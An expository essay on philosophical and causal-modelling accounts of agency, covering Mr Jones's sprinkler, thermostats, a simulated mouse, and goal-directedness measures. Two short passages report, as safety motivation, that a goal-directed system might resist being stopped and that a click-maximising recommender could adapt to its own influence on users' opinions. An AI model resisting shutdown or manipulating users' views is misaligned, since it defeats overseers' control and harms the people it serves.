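# What Makes a System an Agent

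## What counts as an agent, and three conditions often proposed

In philosophy and artificial intelligence research, an agent is a system that acts, as opposed to one in which things merely happen. A woman who jumps into a swimming pool does something, while one whom a friend pushes in does not, even if both fall along the same path and make the same splash. Ferrero, in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency* (2022), contrasts being knocked down by a gust of wind with getting up afterward. He also contrasts raising an arm with having it moved by a spasm or by somebody else. During the spasm, a person is still an agent, in that she has the capacity to act, but she is not the agent of that movement. Sneezes and compulsions are harder to classify. People can usually tell doings from happenings easily, and they need to, since avoiding a charging dog takes different actions from avoiding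 a flying ball.

Agents are harder to identify outside the human case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, a fire burning a log, ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird are all active rather than passive, but the ants and the cat act in a sense in which the fire does not. Defining an agent as whatever makes things happen misses this difference. As Ferrero points out, that definition includes the sun, which causes sunburn, and vinegar, which curdles milk. Some philosophers accept that result. According to *On Action and Integration* (2025), John Hyman holds that a substance acts whenever it causes a change, and that human action is distinguished by the integrated working of a person's cognitive and motor systems. This use of the word is consistent, but it leaves the difference between the cat and the fire unexplained.

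Narrower definitions of agency differ on what counts as an agent. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma counts people and dogs as agents but not trees, because a tree's leaves do not grow as a result of any act of the tree. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) see little reason to deny that a sponge larva is an agent, since it swims towards light and finds a place on the reef to settle. They say the same of a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room and switches itself on when dust builds up. They contrast these with a grain of sand tossed about by a current, which might follow much the same path as the larva but has nothing in it that uses outside information to get anything done.

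### Agents with and without intentions

Philosophers usually start from what they call the standard conception of agency: to be an agent is to be able to act intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces its modern form to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who wrote in the 1950s and 1960s. On this conception an agent can also do things unintentionally, provided that they derive from something intentional. Suppose a woman turns on the light and so alerts a burglar she knows nothing about. She did alert him, because the same event was intentional under another description, "turning on the light". The woman whom her friend pushed into the pool did nothing intentional under any description, so her fall is no action of hers. The conception also ties acting intentionally to acting for a reason, which typically means having a goal and some view of how to reach it.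 (Davidson's further claim, that the reason must cause the action, is a separate theory.)

The trouble is that the conception seems to fit people better than it fits ants. Harry Frankfurt made the point in 1978 with spiders, and the lecture notes *Mind and Reality* set his argument out in steps:

1. A spider's life contains both actions and mere happenings.
2. The contrast between them is the same one that human lives contain.
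3. Spiders do not have intentions and do not deliberate.
4. So intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders (from 1 and 3).
5. So it cannot explain the contrast in people either (from 2 and 4).

Step 3 is partly a zoological question, so *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* pairs the argument with research on spider cognition. Step 2 is easier to resist. A defender of the standard conception can say that it describes one central kind of agency, intentional agency, and that spiders have a more basic kind. But this reply concedes that something can act without intentions. Many accounts now accept this, some of them for organisms as simple as bacteria.

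One could argue that agency requires much more than bacteria can do. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, imagines a bee that keeps trying to reach nectar however much evidence it has of a barrier it cannot pass. She grants that states inside the bee carry information and guide its flight, but she doubts that it is an intentional agent, because a category that held both bees and adult humans, who plan and weigh up moral options, would support few interesting generalisations. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, has the opposite worry, that those who start from human intentional action find it hard to say anything positive about simpler forms of agency. The two worries are compatible because O'Brien is marking out intentional agents, a class within the wider one that Pacherie wants to understand. Ferrero notes that "intentional" itself has a weak sense, which means little more than purposive,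 and a strong one that includes planning, knowledge of one's own aims and a readiness to give reasons. The question of what separates agents from things that merely move or react concerns the wider class, so it would be a mistake to define agents in the strong sense at the outset.

Agency in this wide sense is also distinct from consciousness, intelligence and moral responsibility. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung) describes agency without reference to experience, and treats it as an open empirical question whether a system could be an agent in every respect and feel nothing. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) goes further and argues that neither action nor the other capacities behind moral agency require consciousness. Bacteria avoid noxious substances with little or no intelligence. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, solves a very hard problem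 but takes no action beyond its predictions, and Chai and Railton observe that people do not typically count such systems as agents. They do connect agency with intelligence, since a system that acts can learn from the results of its actions. Responsibility requires more than agency. A dog that chases a cyclist is acting, but nobody can ask it for a justification, and O'Brien mentions children and adults under duress as intentional agents who may fall short of full freedom or responsibility.

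### Mr Jones and his sprinkler

If requiring intention is too strict and requiring only that a system make things happen is too loose, the definition of an agent must fall somewhere in between. The Causal Incentives Working Group uses causal modelling to study agents, especially artificial ones. Writing for the group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues propose three features that agents of every size share, from bacteria to governments, and illustrate them using Mr Jones, who has a lawn and a sprinkler.

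Mr Jones has options. He can turn the sprinkler on or leave it off. The paper represents his decision as a random variable, a quantity that can take any of several values, here "watering" and "not watering". It requires only "a sense in which it could either go one way or another", and does not specify that sense. The decision can still have causes and be predictable. Mr Jones has a choice even if a neighbour knows that he waters on every dry evening. On this reading the condition is easy to meet. Even a thermostat has options, though only over the output of a heater.

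He also has influence, because whether he waters affects how green the grass becomes. Influence varies a great deal. A language model has more of it when millions of people use it than when only its developers can. Influence does not always take effort. Ferrero describes agents who let events run while things are going their way but stand ready to step in, like a sailor with a fair wind. Mr Jones does much the same if he leaves the sprinkler off because rain is coming. MacDermott and colleagues include this condition because, they write, behaviour must have consequences for an agent to be "relevant". That is a good reason to care more about agents with influence, but a weaker reason to think that a system without influence could not be an agent.

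Finally, he has a preference, and it drives what he does. Mr Jones waters because watering makes the grass green. If the grass did not need water, he probably would not bother. One could check this by an intervention, a change made from outside to one part of the situation. For example, one could replace the lawn with a variety of grass that needs less water and see whether he waters less. If he does, his behaviour has adapted to a change in its consequences. MacDermott and colleagues call this a kind of backwards causality, since what the watering leads to helps to explain the watering. Mr Jones's habits change because of a fact about the new grass, which he has to be in a position to adjust to, so nothing travels back in time.

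The paper calls preference the most important of the three because it defines agency as goal-directedness, which means acting as if one were trying to steer the world in some particular direction. Neither options nor influence involves a direction. Suppose Mr Jones replaces himself with a timer that switches the sprinkler on or off at random each evening. The timer has options, because it could go either way, and influence, because it makes the grass greener. But if he paves over the lawn, the timer will go on watering the paving as before, because the water's effects have no bearing on when the timer releases it. The timer lacks only Mr Jones's preference, and hardly anyone would call it an agent.

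There is also a practical motive. In introducing their group's work, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues contrast a dangerous agent with an asteroid on course for Earth. The asteroid may do enormous harm, but it will not resist being deflected, whereas a system that adapts its behaviour to keep reaching the same outcome might resist attempts to stop it.

### Causes, powers and interpretations

On a causal account, whether a preference drives Mr Jones's watering depends on what produces his behaviour, or on how that behaviour responds to interventions. Davidson looked for the right beliefs and desires among the causes of an action. Everitt and colleagues say more generally that a goal-directed system is one whose goals cause its behaviour.

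On a dispositional account, agency consists in powers or tendencies to behave in certain ways in certain circumstances. A power can exist without producing its result, which Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, counts in favour of the approach. A cat that crouches all afternoon at an empty mousehole is trying to catch a mouse even though it never does. Other philosophers who take this approach think of agency as a two-way power, to make something the case or to make it not the case, which makes Mr Jones's options part of the account. Buckareff argues that such a power is nothing over and above simpler ones.

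On an interpretive account, a system has goals if it makes good sense to treat it as having them. The best-known version is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Dung adopts a version of it for the most basic form of goal-directedness. Saying that a chess program is trying to capture the queen often helps people predict its moves, but nobody can predict a pocket calculator any better by saying that it wants to get its sums right.

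A disagreement between instrumentalists and realists underlies these accounts. An instrumentalist says that a system has goals if ascribing them predicts its behaviour well. A realist also requires real states inside the system that play the part of goals. The two will agree about Mr Jones, since he is easy to predict and presumably also has such states, but they may disagree about machines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on agency, an instrumentalist faces no obvious obstacle to ascribing mental states to an artificial system, whereas for a realist it is far from obvious that such a system has anything inside it to justify the ascription. The dispute is ongoing, and IVADO (2026), a research consortium in Montreal, put it to a symposium panel in similar terms, asking whether adequate behaviour is enough to make an artificial system an agent or whether one has to know about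 its internal states.

The sprinkler example is not explicitly realist or instrumentalist about goals. MacDermott and colleagues write that agents "(act as if) they have preferences", and the bracketed words let an instrumentalist accept the condition as it stands. A realist will want to remove them. An instrumentalist can still hold that goals do not depend entirely on the observer. Dung, following Dennett, holds that the patterns of behaviour that make it useful to ascribe goals exist whether or not anybody notices them.

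### How a case tests a condition

A condition is necessary for agency if nothing can be an agent without meeting it, and sufficient if everything that meets it is an agent. A single counterexample can refute either claim. A clear case of an agent that lacks the condition shows that it is not necessary, which is how Frankfurt used spiders to argue that agency does not require intention. Vinegar makes things happen but is clearly not an agent, so making things happen is not sufficient for agency.

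Conditions that are insufficient individually can still be sufficient together. Dung describes a robot that selects its movements entirely at random. It starts moving without help and affects the things around it, so it has options and influence in the sense of the sprinkler example. Dung denies that it is an agent because it has no goal, even in the most minimal sense. If he is right, options and influence together are not enough for agency, and whether a system that has both is an agent depends on preference.

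Someone defending a condition against a counterexample can argue that the system does meet the condition. She can also deny that the verdict on the case is clear. Himma's trees, for example, seem plainly not to be agents, but this is less clear if, as Dung holds, every living thing is minimally goal-directed. Or she can restrict the word "agent". In a footnote, MacDermott and colleagues grant that some people would call a completely paralysed person an agent, but reply that they do not use the term that way. Restricting the word is fair when done openly, but it settles only how they will use it.

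Instrumentalists and realists may disagree about whether a system has preferences at all, which makes some verdicts even harder to agree on. MacDermott and colleagues place the thermostat on the scale of agency, some way below a fish. Ferrero suspects that a good account of purpose should exclude physical systems that simply tend towards an equilibrium, and on some descriptions a thermostat does only that.

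## The thermostat and self-correcting behaviour

A thermostat is about the simplest device that people describe as trying to do something. Suppose somebody turns the dial of one to 20°C, which is then its set point, and connects it to an electric heater. The sensor in many older models is a strip made of two metals. It bends as it cools, because one metal shrinks more than the other, and when it has bent far enough it closes a switch. In the version that the computer scientist John McCarthy described in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the switching rule has three parts:

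- If the room is a degree below the set point, turn the heater on.
- If it is a degree above, turn the heater off.
- In between, leave the heater as it is.

The last part stops the heater from flicking on and off around 20°C. Instead, the room warms to 21°C with the heater on, then cools to 19°C with it off.

Suppose that it is 5°C outside, that the heater gives out 3,000 watts, and that the room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outdoors. At 20°C it loses 1,500 watts, so the heater runs about half the time. If somebody opens a window a little, the loss rises to 160 watts per degree, or 2,400 watts at 20°C. The thermostat does not detect the open window, but the room cools to 19°C sooner and takes longer to get back to 21°C, so the same rule now keeps the heater on for about four-fifths of the time. If the window is wide open and the loss rises to 250 watts per degree,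 the heater cannot keep up. The room settles at 17°C with the heater on continuously, because the thermostat has no other way to warm it.

### Purpose as negative feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, argued that some machines have purposes in the same sense that animals do. Their essay helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for forecasting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

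"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the behaving object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because although people build clocks for a purpose, a clock moves towards no final condition. The torpedo steers by negative feedback, in which the gap between the system and its goal controls what the system does and restrains movements that would otherwise carry it past the goal. If the correction is too strong, the system overshoots, corrects again and overshoots by more. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare such a machine to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

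The essay does not mention thermostats, but its account of self-correcting behaviour fits them well. The error is the difference between the room's temperature and the set point. The heating comes on when the room is a degree too cold and stops when it is a degree too warm. This kind of thermostat responds only after the room has cooled, so it is like the amoeba, which merely follows whatever it is reacting to. It does not predict, as the cat does when it runs towards where the mouse is going to be. As with Mr Jones's watering, the account does not need a cause that comes later than its effect.

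Feedback is less convincing as an account of purpose in general. A snake may strike at a frog too fast for any signal from the frog to correct the movement. Rosenblueth and colleagues still count the strike as purposeful because they require signals from the goal only "at some time". But a cat waiting at an empty mousehole also seems to have a purpose, and it never gets a signal from a mouse. The thermostat avoids this difficulty because it stores its set point and needs only the room's temperature to compare with it.

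### A ball in a bowl

A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl also ends up in a definite place and returns there after a push. Rosenblueth and colleagues would not call this purposeful, because they allow purpose only in active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy, and the ball's energy comes from whoever lifted it to the rim. They are right to exclude the ball, but their reason looks wrong because it also excludes a soaring bird. The bird is their own example of passive behaviour, since it uses the energy of the air, but it may well be soaring towards something.

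Later writers looked instead at the pattern of behaviour. The biologist Gerd Sommerhoff, in 1950, and the philosopher Ernest Nagel, over the following decades, developed two tests, now usually called plasticity and persistence. Behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the same end from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if the system compensates for disturbances that would otherwise keep it from that end. The thermostat passes both tests, within limits. It brings the room to about 20°C from 10°C or 15°C, in one long burst of heating or several short ones, and it compensates for a slightly open window.

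A ball rolling in a bowl also passes this test, since it reaches the bottom from anywhere on the rim, straight down or in a spiral, and a flick on the way only delays it. Nagel therefore required that the disturbance and the correction be independent, meaning that the laws of nature would allow either without the other. The ball fails this requirement because displacing it to the left produces a pull to the right. The thermostat meets it because no law of nature makes a heater run when a room is cold. If someone cuts the wire, the room can be cold with the heater off, so the heater responds to the cold because of how somebody arranged the parts.

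This separates the two cases, though the result depends on what one holds fixed. Somebody could also flatten the bowl, and then the ball would stay wherever it was put. Excluding the ball requires treating the shape of the bowl as a background condition and the wire as a part of the system that could have been different, and it is not obvious what justifies treating them differently.

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from any point in a larger set, its basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite perturbations. A ball in a valley meets this definition. Billiard balls bouncing around a table do not, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle doesn't either, because a water molecule moved outside would have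 no tendency to go back.

Flint considers the ball only a weak case, because a case is stronger when it can absorb a wider range of perturbations. The ball recovers from changes to its position and velocity, but not from a change of shape, since a cube would not roll. If the system also includes a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, it can cope with a barrier across the slope, because the robot lifts the ball over it. Flint also asks whether a microscopic change would give the system a different target. Altering a few memory cells would do this to the robot, but no such change would send the ball anywhere else. A digital thermostat resembles the robot here, since changing the stored set point is enough to make the whole room settle at 16°C. But it absorbs a much narrower range of perturbations than the robot does, coping with draughts and cold nights but not with a cut wire.

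The ball is not a counterexample to Flint's definition, because he is defining optimising systems, not agents. He counts a growing tree as an optimising system but not as a goal-directed agent. The ball does show that reliably reaching the same end is not sufficient for agency. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) adds that Flint's definition leaves open which part of an optimising system is the agent and which part is its environment. The paper points out that finding a part that easily redirects the system does not settle this, because changing almost any part alters where the system ends up. For example, a room will settle at a lower temperature if someone turns down the thermostat's dial, but also if someone puts a warm lamp next to the sensor.

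### Beliefs for thermostats

McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", ascribes three possible beliefs to the thermostat: that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. He also ascribes one goal to it, that the room should be OK, but no belief about whether the heater is on. He thinks an ascription is good if the beliefs are reasonably consistent and change with what the machine observes, and if the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals. He also prefers to ascribe fewer beliefs if they account for the behaviour equally well. This excludes stones, because a belief would not help to account for anything a stone does.

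John Searle found this absurd. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints his story of asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed and being told the same three things. But McCarthy claimed less than the story suggests. He wrote that the thermostat need not understand the concept of "too cold", that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to it to see how it works, and that he was doing so partly as a provocation. He still saw modest benefits in ascribing them. The same three beliefs apply to thermostats that measure temperature by different mechanisms, and saying that a thermostat with cut wires still knows the room is cold may help a repairman find the fault.

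Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, builds a general theory on this kind of usefulness. He describes three ways of predicting what a system will do. We take the physical stance when we predict from the system's material and the laws of physics. We take the design stance when we assume that it will work as designed, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. We take the intentional stance when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. For example, we can predict that a chess computer will not take your knight because it knows that it would then lose a rook, and it does not want that. "More modestly", Dennett adds, a thermostat will turn off the boiler once it comes to believe that the room is warm enough. He holds that being a believer is just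 being a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts.

Dennett himself raises the obvious objection that the strategy works for too many things, including the lectern in his lecture room. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can correctly predict that it will stay put. He answers that this adds no predictive power, because everybody already knew the lectern would not move and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With a chess computer, by contrast, working out what a good player would do is often the only practical way to guess the next move.

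This reply seems to make having beliefs depend on who is watching. An engineer who understands the thermostat can predict it without the intentional stance, and Robert Nozick imagined Martians clever enough to predict human beings without it too, particle by particle. Dennett replies that observers can choose which stance to take, but not how well it works. Even if the Martians foresaw every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he ordered 500 shares, they would miss a real pattern unless they also saw that countless other movements, by him or somebody else, would have had the same effect on the market.

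That argument works well for stockbrokers but less well for the thermostat, because the switching rule describes the thermostat's behaviour completely. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes that one may explain behaviour by wants and beliefs only when doing so unites episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. This condition would exclude the thermostat. It would also exclude a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical, since one stimulus and one movement cover everything it does, and there is no need to mention a desire for food. An animal that gets food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells, meets the condition because all that its movements share is that they tend to get it fed. A good chess program also meets it, because the moves that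 save a rook in different positions may have nothing else in common.

A thermostat does not qualify as an agent. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett notes that we can replace the claim that it keeps the room near 68°F with a statement of the temperatures at which its switch closes and opens. A single mechanism explains that statement, so he concludes that the goal-based account is false. McCarthy could answer that thermostats with different mechanisms share three beliefs: that the room is too hot, too cold or just right. But they also share the switching rule, which involves no beliefs, so we can identify what they have in common from the design stance.

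Dennett himself calls the thermostat "as degenerate a case" of an intentional system as could hold anyone's attention for more than a moment. His reason concerns the device rather than the observer, since he thinks its states are hardly about anything in particular. The same mechanism could control the water in a tank if it were connected to a float and a valve, or the speed of a train if it were connected differently. Taken by itself, it can at most be said to believe that something is too much one way or the other, and that belief is about a particular boiler only because somebody has attached the mechanism to that boiler.

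But suppose the thermostat could also see people shivering, hear them say they are cold, and use its knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is probably chilly. Suppose it also bought its own fuel and checked the draught-proofing. Each addition makes the device harder to move to a tank or a train without rebuilding it, and so leaves fewer possible interpretations of what its states are about. Eventually only one interpretation is left in practice, though others always remain possible in principle. Dennett thinks one can then say that the thermostat has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in.

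Dennett and Bennett disagree less about the thermostat than they first appear to. Both think that far too little happens inside it for it to be like an animal, and both allow that the difference is one of degree. Bennett adds that some things are too simple to be on the scale at all. That seems true of the thermostat, since ascribing a desire to it doesn't help us predict anything that we couldn't already predict from its switching rule.

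### A heater that cools

Kenton and colleagues also conclude that the thermostat is not an agent. On their view, an agent is a system that would change its policy, its rule for what to do in each situation it can observe, if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose somebody alters the heater so that it cools the room. When the temperature falls to 19°C, the thermostat still turns the heater on. The room gets colder, so the heater stays on and cools it further. The installed thermostat does not change its policy, so it does not meet their definition.

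An open window also changes how much a minute of heating warms the room, but only the thermostat's output changes in response. Its rule stays the same and happens to keep working. Mr Jones, however, changes his rule when he gets grass that needs less water, and leaves the sprinkler off on evenings when he would once have turned it on. McCarthy saw the thermostat's limits in his own house, where the upstairs rooms overheated because a valve had stuck. The controller kept trying to shut off the hot water and could not detect that it had failed. He and his family adapted by turning off the whole system until the house had cooled.

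*Discovering Agents* shares three authors with a later post by MacDermott and colleagues, which puts the thermostat low on a scale of agency instead of ruling it out. The post treats adaptation as one of several dimensions and allows it to happen slowly, even over evolutionary time. On that approach, a thermostat rates above zero on options and influence, but not on adaptation unless redesigning it counts.

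Kenton and colleagues take the thermostat's designers into account. If the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have built the thermostat differently, for instance with its switch reversed. The thermostat and the process that created it therefore adapt as a combined system, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that this system is an agent. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that creates them.

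Including the designers in the test helps show whether there is a goal behind some piece of behaviour. The thermostat suits its heater because somebody wanted warm rooms, which examining the device alone would not reveal. Including them is much less useful for showing which system has the goal. Kenton and colleagues' example of something that is not an agent is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, since it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. But if a plumber had picked the rock, she would have picked a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the rock and the plumber together would pass the test. Nobody would conclude that the rock shares her goal. The thermostat does more than the rock without its makers' involvement, but the test with the altered heater does not measure that, and including the designers attributes the goal to them.

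Fred Dretske came to a similar view by asking what explains a thermostat's behaviour. His *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* distinguishes an event's triggering cause from its structuring cause, which is whatever made the trigger have that effect. For example, moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement because of the computer's hardware and programming. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, gives his own thermostat as an example. A fall in temperature below 68°F triggers the heating, but it turns on the heater and not the washing machine because of what someone did in the past.

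On Dretske's theory, a state inside an animal becomes a belief when, through learning, it comes to control the animal's movements because of what it indicates about the animal's surroundings. The belief then helps to explain what the animal does. The metal strip in a thermostat also controls the heater because of what it indicates, but people gave it that job for their own purposes, and those purposes explain why a cold room leads to heating.

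It is less clear that the thermostat fails to be an agent because it has no history of learning. Ludwig asks us to imagine a person who came into existence five minutes ago. We would still explain what he does by his reasons, although he has had almost no time to learn anything. Bennett likewise thinks we can have grounds for ascribing wants to an animal without any view of how it came to be that way, and he says his complaint about thermostats has nothing to do with their being artefacts. If they are right, whether a thermostat is an agent does not depend on its makers. One that formed by accident, with no one's purposes behind it, would be no more of an agent than one from a factory.

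A thermostat might be an agent if it recorded whether the room warmed up after it turned the heater on, and reversed its switching rule if the room cooled instead. McCarthy wanted something similar after the trouble with his valve, a system that could detect whether its actions had succeeded and adapt if they had not. If the heater were altered to cool the room, this thermostat would let the room cool for a while, then reverse its rule and keep the machine off when the room was cold. It would have adapted without help from its designers. Even on Dretske's theory, what had happened to the device since it was built would partly explain the new rule. The designers would still have chosen its goal, but that doesn't rule out agency, because a guard dog is an agent even though its trainer chooses what it guards.

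## A simulated mouse and the causal test for goals

A thermostat that learned to reverse its switching rule would meet Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, because it would adapt its policy to a change in what its actions do. They apply the definition to a simulated mouse in a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left, and the mouse has to choose before it knows where the cheese is.

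A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese in two ways. It can arrive on the right and find the cheese there, with probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, or slip to the left and find the cheese there, with probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. Its total chance of getting the cheese is therefore 0.7. A mouse that chooses left has a chance of 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3.

Now suppose the cheese is usually on the left, so that q = 0.1. The two figures swap, and left becomes the better choice. The same happens if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice is so slippery that p = 0.25, because the mouse is then more likely to reach the right-hand square by setting off to the left. The advantage of choosing right is always (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is 0.4 at first, −0.4 after either change alone, and 0.4 again after both.

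The mouse is an agent under this definition if it switches to the left after learning that the cheese or the ice has changed. A clockwork mouse that always goes right is not an agent, because it keeps going right after the change. Before the change it gets the cheese on 70% of trials, as often as any mouse could, but Kenton and colleagues would call this success an accident, like that of the rock that blocks the pipe. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts their definition under the name "functional agency", to make clear that it concerns what a system does and not what it experiences.

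### Finding decisions by experiment

Even a clever mouse would go the wrong way if somebody moved the cheese once without warning, so the test needs changes that last long enough for the mouse to learn about them. The variables in each trial are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. To allow for lasting changes, Kenton and colleagues pair each variable with a mechanism, the rule that governs it from trial to trial. The mechanism is the mouse's policy for the choice, p for the position and q for the cheese. An experimenter changes a mechanism for every trial, lets the mouse settle into new habits and then observes its policy over many trials.

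Their algorithm first tests which variables respond to which others. It takes two variables, holds the rest fixed, changes one of the two, and records an arrow if the other changes. This produces arrows from p and q to the policy for the adaptive mouse, but none for the clockwork mouse, whose policy stays the same whatever happens to the ice and the cheese.

The algorithm then finds the reason for each arrow by cutting connections. If the experimenter carries the mouse to the same square whatever it chooses, the mouse's policy stops responding to q, so it had responded to q because of what its choice led to. If she instead hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse is, its policy stops responding to p, so the ice mattered to the mouse only because it affected the chance of getting cheese. The model contains nothing beyond the cheese that could explain the response to q in the same way.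 The algorithm therefore labels the choice as a decision and the cheese as the utility that the decision serves.

The experimenter has to choose her changes well. If she lowers q only to 0.6, right is still the better choice, so the adaptive mouse behaves just like the clockwork one.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm labels every variable correctly if five assumptions hold:

- Every agent responds to every change in the best possible way.
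- An agent with several equally good policies always picks the same one.
- Only decisions respond to changes because of where they lead.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way she likes.
- Each agent's decisions and utilities are connected with one another and separate from those of other agents.

No real mouse always responds in the best possible way. Under weaker conditions, the algorithm can still find the mouse's decisions, but it may also label other things as decisions. The requirement that agents be separate excludes a person and a robot who share a goal, and the algorithm wrongly assigns all their decisions to one agent. Assuming that only decisions respond because of their consequences is close to assuming the definition itself. The proof shows that the experiments track the definition, but it gives someone who rejects the definition no reason to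 accept it.

Even imagined experiments of this kind can reveal goals that a system's design seems to rule out. A program that recommends articles to maximize clicks might push people towards extreme views, because extreme views make their clicks easier to predict. Some researchers suggested rewarding the program for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions would not increase its reward. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers would often fit that model to data on past users. If people's opinions then responded differently to recommendations, the predicted clicks would change, and so would the program's policy. The program would be adapting to its own influence on people's opinions, which the proposal aimed to prevent.

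The labels also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If she records the mouse's position but not the cheese, the algorithm labels the position as the utility. Some learning programs have one part that acts and another that estimates how much reward each action will bring. The algorithm finds two agents in a detailed description of such a program and one in a coarser description. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions as accurate, and say that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the choice of variables.

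### Scoring behaviour by how well a goal predicts it

The causal test gives only a yes or no answer. It also relies on a distinction between mechanisms and other variables. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) consider this distinction arbitrary, because the same causal model can contain an agent or not depending on whether some of its variables are labelled as mechanisms. They instead propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), based on Dennett's intentional stance. MEG measures how much better one can predict behaviour by assuming that it serves a given utility function than by guessing at random.

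In their version of the mouse's world there is no ice, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse sees where it is before moving. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. Imperfect mice can have goals too, so MacDermott and colleagues compare the mouse with a whole family of model mice. Each model makes a move with a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the move's expected utility and β is a number that stands for how reliably the model pursues utility. With β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always making the best move. Each model is the most random mouse that could do as well as it does ("entropy" is a measure of randomness), so it builds in no assumptions about the mouse beyond its rate of success. The score is:

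MEG = max over β of E[ln Pᵦ(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

Here s is what the mouse sees, d is the move it makes, and n is the number of moves available to it. Pᵦ(d | s) is the probability the model gives that move, and E is the average over what the mouse actually does. If the mouse makes several decisions, the formula becomes a sum with one term for each.

Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese with probability 0.8. The model that fits it best has β = ln 2. The weights for the two moves are then 2 and ½, so the model gives the move toward the cheese a probability of 2/2½ = 0.8. The average of ln Pᵦ is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum.

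In general, the score runs from 0 for random behaviour up to the sum of ln n over all the decisions, where n is the number of moves available at each one. The maximum grows with the number of decisions because a long run of successes is better evidence of a goal than one success. Ten choices between two moves, for example, allow a score of up to 6.9. The score is also 0 if the mouse's moves don't affect the utility, as when the utility depends only on whether the sun rises. This holds however regularly the mouse behaves, because every model then gives every move the same probability.

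Utility has no natural unit, so it should not matter whether the cheese is worth 1 or 2. Doubling all the utilities halves the best-fitting β and leaves the predictions unchanged. If β were fixed at 1, the method would assign the moves of a mouse that always gets the cheese a probability of 0.88 on the original scale and 0.98 on the doubled one, and the mouse would seem more goal-directed only because the units changed.

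A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, because the best-fitting β is then negative and the prediction is just as good. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by arguing that such consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. They add that the score could be given a minus sign whenever a system does worse than chance. The minus sign seems worth having, since the unsigned score shows that the mouse's behaviour is related to the cheese but not whether the mouse is trying to get it.

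The score also reflects only the circumstances in which the system has been observed. In the icy world with the cheese mostly on the right, the clockwork mouse always makes the better choice, so it scores the full 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the circumstances, as in the causal test, might separate true goals from spurious ones, and in this case it does. Suppose q is 0.9 in half the trials and 0.1 in the other half, and the same β must apply to both. If a model given q assigns a higher probability to right in one half, it must assign an equally high probability to left in the other, so it can do no better than a coin toss at predicting a mouse that always goes right. The clockwork mouse's score falls to 0, while a mouse that switches sides keeps its 0.69.

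### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already formalised Dennett's idea in another way. They compare two explanations of a system's behaviour, one treating it as a device whose rule maps inputs directly to outputs and the other as an agent that pursues some goal more or less competently. They give each explanation a starting probability of one half and use Bayes' theorem to update these as they observe the behaviour. In the ideal version of the method, rules and goals with shorter descriptions start out more probable. A falling stone is easier to explain as a device, because a goal of reaching the ground would not account for its curved path. The network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is easier to explain as an agent, because its goal of winning is much shorter to describe than its mechanism, which would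 take an enormous list of numbers.

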